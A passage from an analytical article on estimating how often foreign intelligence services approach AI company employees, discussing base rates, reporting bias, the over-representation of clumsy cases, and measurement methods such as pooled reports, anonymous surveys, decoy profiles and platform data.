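The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If 1 in 100 messages were state-run, the same sign would raise the chance to about 17%. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 0.2%. With the original starting figure, two such signs would raise the chance to about 29% and three to about 89%, provided the signs were independent. They are not, because a fraudster who invents a company may well also offer too much money and ask to move to an encrypted app. Two or three signs together are therefore weaker evidence than these percentages imply.

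A message with a 2% chance of being an intelligence approach can still be worth reporting, because a report takes a few minutes and the security team may have seen the same sender before. But a team that counted every message with the warning sign as an approach would record 3,057 approaches when there had been 100.

### Why the trend is unclear

The New York Times reported in December 2026 that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. According to IANS, the newspaper relied on court records and more than 20 interviews. The people interviewed may be right, but the number of reported approaches can rise even if the number of actual approaches does not.

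Suppose there are 500 approaches every year. If employees notice 20% of them and report 30% of those, security teams hear of 30. If training raises those rates to 30% and 40%, the teams hear of 60. Reports would double even if foreign services did nothing differently. Better noticing and reporting could explain some or all of the near-doubling of suspected honeypot incidents that a member of Google's security team described, since Google was among the companies that issued new advice to staff that year.

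New security teams can have the same effect, because more investigators can follow up and attribute more reports. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which show that Anthropic and OpenAI together made 55 counterintelligence hires in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 23 in all of 2025. But the hiring may itself be a response to more approaches.

Press interest also affects what becomes public. The encounter at the gym happened earlier in 2026, but the Times reported it in December, about five weeks after its first article on Nvidia. An editor might well have found the engineer's story less newsworthy before the Nvidia affair.

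Defence contractors have much better records than AI companies, but even their trend is hard to interpret. IANS reports that suspicious contact reports fell by nearly a third in the 2025 financial year, from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. Over the same period, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified about 2,900 incidents, up from more than 2,700. Contractors may have sent in fewer weak reports, or the agency may have become better at recognising real incidents.

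The next total may be no easier to interpret, because a new awareness campaign might cause any further rise in reports. DCSA, the same agency, announced the campaign, "Your Work is Their Target", in January 2026. It urges contractors to update their training and encourages employees to file reports. The agency had good reasons for the campaign, since the exploitation of experts, for instance through paid consultations, accounts for 21% in its breakdown of foreign entities' methods.

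The number of prosecutions depends on how many people are working on them. According to IANS, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Its disbandment could reduce new cases even if theft stayed level. The Super Intelligence Task Force, which the Justice Department announced on 5 November 2026, could bring the number back up.

### A share of what?

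Calculating a base rate requires both a count of approaches and the number of people who could have been approached, which changes quickly at AI companies. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. If each OpenAI employee's risk had stayed the same, the company's growth alone would have roughly doubled the number of approaches.

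A company-wide rate also hides large differences between roles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company with 10,000 employees knows of 50 who were approached in a year, or 0.5% of its staff. If all 50 were among the 500 employees who could reach model weights or knew the main training methods, the rate in that group would be 10%. The companies do not appear to publish how many employees have such access or knowledge.

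It is also unclear whom to include and how to count repeated contacts. InternetUA's summary lists board members, personal assistants and ordinary engineers with access to restricted data as possible targets. Contractors and people who recently left may know as much as current employees. An engineer who receives ten messages from the same fake recruiter could count as one person approached or as ten contacts.

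### Why the known cases may be the clumsy ones

Many of the publicly known cases look amateurish. Uren (2026), in *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, notes that the circuit board Alfozan allegedly hid in a conference room sells for $13.90, and calls the alleged attempt "almost comically amateur". The judge in Linwei Ding's case called the theft feeble. Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of stalking Palantir staff, allegedly ran a red light while following a woman, who then called the police.

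Nobody has proved that an intelligence service directed any of the three. Even if services directed all of them, the cases would be a poor guide to how skilled those services usually are, because clumsy operations are easier to catch.

Extending the invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 of the 500 approaches in a year are clumsy, and each has a 0.0051 chance of becoming a published case. The other 450 are skilled and each have a 0.0001 chance. The average chance is still 0.0006, and the expected number of published cases is still 0.3. But the clumsy 10% of approaches would account for 85% of the expected published cases. The calculation assumes that skilled approaches exist, so it isn't evidence that they do.

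The public record also over-represents people who are free to speak and have a reason to. Investigative journalists, a House committee and a student journalist at Stanford have publicly described suspicious contacts. An engineer with a confidentiality agreement and valuable company shares has much less reason to do so. This may partly explain why so few AI staff have given such accounts, even if intelligence services do contact them.

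### Pooled reports

Companies could send their reports of suspicious contacts, with employees' names removed, to a single trusted body. That body could compare the reports, check them with an intelligence agency and publish totals. Public knowledge would then depend less on whether any one company chose to publicise a case. Sharing reports this way would also help investigators link contacts at different companies, as official reporting already does for defence contractors.

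The totals would still leave out anything staff missed or chose not to report, and they would rise after every training session. A similar problem affects the confidential system that NASA has run since 1976 for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report safety incidents. The reports help find hazards, but NASA warns that their number cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

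Statisticians can sometimes use two lists of cases to estimate how many are on neither. Suppose a company's security team knows of 40 approaches and the FBI knows of 30 to the same company, with six on both lists. The FBI has found six of the company's 40, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all approaches, the total is 30 ÷ 0.15, or 200. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method works only if the two lists are independent and every approach is about equally easy to find. If the company passes its reports to the FBI, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will also be too low if some approaches are so skilful that neither side finds them.

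The US rules for cleared contractors are the nearest working example, but they are compulsory and do not apply to AI companies in general. In a voluntary system, companies would need to get something in return. DiMolfetta has reported that some executives already complain of one-sided cooperation with the government on spying.

Figures could also come from the agencies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies has suggested that Congress could require them to report on foreign attempts to recruit American workers with specialised skills, according to ASIS International's *DOGE Danger*. Such a report would cover only the attempts the agencies knew about. Unless it counted AI company staff separately, readers could not pick them out any better than they can in existing official counts.

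### Anonymous surveys

An outside group could ask AI staff whether anyone had contacted them suspiciously in the past year. A good survey would capture contacts that employees had noticed but never reported, and the group could calculate a rate because it would know how many people it had surveyed.

Greitens and Truex ran a similar survey in spring 2018, asking 562 China scholars about repression they had experienced during their research, to find out how common it was (Truex, *Researching China in Hard Times*). About 9% said that the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years (Greitens and Truex, *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*). Other researchers can reuse the method: *Researching China from Japan* (2025) describes an adapted version, carried out among China scholars in Japan in March 2025.

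AI staff would be harder to survey. A scholar invited to tea knows that the invitation came from the authorities, whereas an engineer who gets a strange message usually doesn't know who sent it. The survey would therefore measure suspicious contacts rather than intelligence approaches. The result might also be too high if people who had had such contacts were more likely to answer, or too low if frightened employees refused.

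A survey of a few hundred people can also miss rare cases. If none of 562 randomly chosen employees had noticed a suspicious contact, the true share would probably be below about 0.5%. In a workforce of 10,000, that could still mean 50 people.

A survey can protect respondents by having each one toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether that person was approached. If 52% answer "yes", the estimated true share is 4%, because about half answered "yes" due to the coin and 4% of the other half did so truthfully. But with 562 respondents, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, so the result would be compatible with no approaches.

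Survey results also go out of date. Truex wrote that his survey had a short "shelf life", partly because the pandemic halted research in China in 2020. A survey of AI staff, which no group appears to have published, might age even faster because the companies hire so quickly.

### Decoy profiles

Researchers could create profiles of imaginary AI engineers on networking sites and record who contacts them. Computer scientists call such decoys "honeypots", though the term doesn't refer to seduction here as it does in espionage. The researchers would see every message, so the method would not depend on employees noticing or reporting an approach.

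Researchers have already used decoys inside an organisation's network. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020), a research review, describes a study that added artificial profiles to an organisation's networks on LinkedIn and Xing, a German equivalent. The profiles received friend requests meant for the organisation's employees, and the researchers analysed the senders. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the US government to use decoys against foreign recruiters, according to ASIS International.

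Decoys would mostly catch senders who write to many people. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), another review, reports that existing decoys mainly detect spammers rather than other social attacks. An intelligence service that chose its targets from a research paper's author list, or through a mutual friend, would not come across a decoy engineer.

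A count of messages would also depend as much on the profile's design as on the senders. In one study described in the 2020 review, improved decoys caught spammers 26 times as fast as ordinary ones. Researchers could learn more by comparing pairs of profiles that were identical except that one named a frontier AI company as the employer. Any difference in the messages would measure interest in that employer, but it would not show which senders worked for a state.

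Decoys also raise an ethical problem because they deceive the honest recruiters and engineers who write to them. LinkedIn requires members to use their real identities, so researchers would need its permission to create decoys there.

### Platform data

Networking sites have the best data on the denominator, because they know roughly how many messages a company's employees receive. LinkedIn regularly publishes how many fake accounts it blocks or removes, and the total for six months is in the tens of millions. These figures include all kinds of spammers and fraudsters and do not show whom the accounts contacted. A more useful figure would be the number of frontier AI employees who received messages from accounts that LinkedIn later linked to a state.

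OpenAI has published some relevant evidence, describing ChatGPT users who drafted e-mails for supposed consultancies. But it described only selected cases and gave no total, and it could see only what the users typed into ChatGPT.

Platform figures would not include a paid intermediary who wrote under a real name, or any conversation that moved to another app after the first message. They would also depend on how hard the platform looked. ASIS International reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the government to press LinkedIn to monitor suspicious activity more closely, especially job advertisements for former officials with security clearances. If LinkedIn did so and removed twice as many accounts, outsiders could not tell whether there were more fake recruiters or LinkedIn had found a larger share of them.
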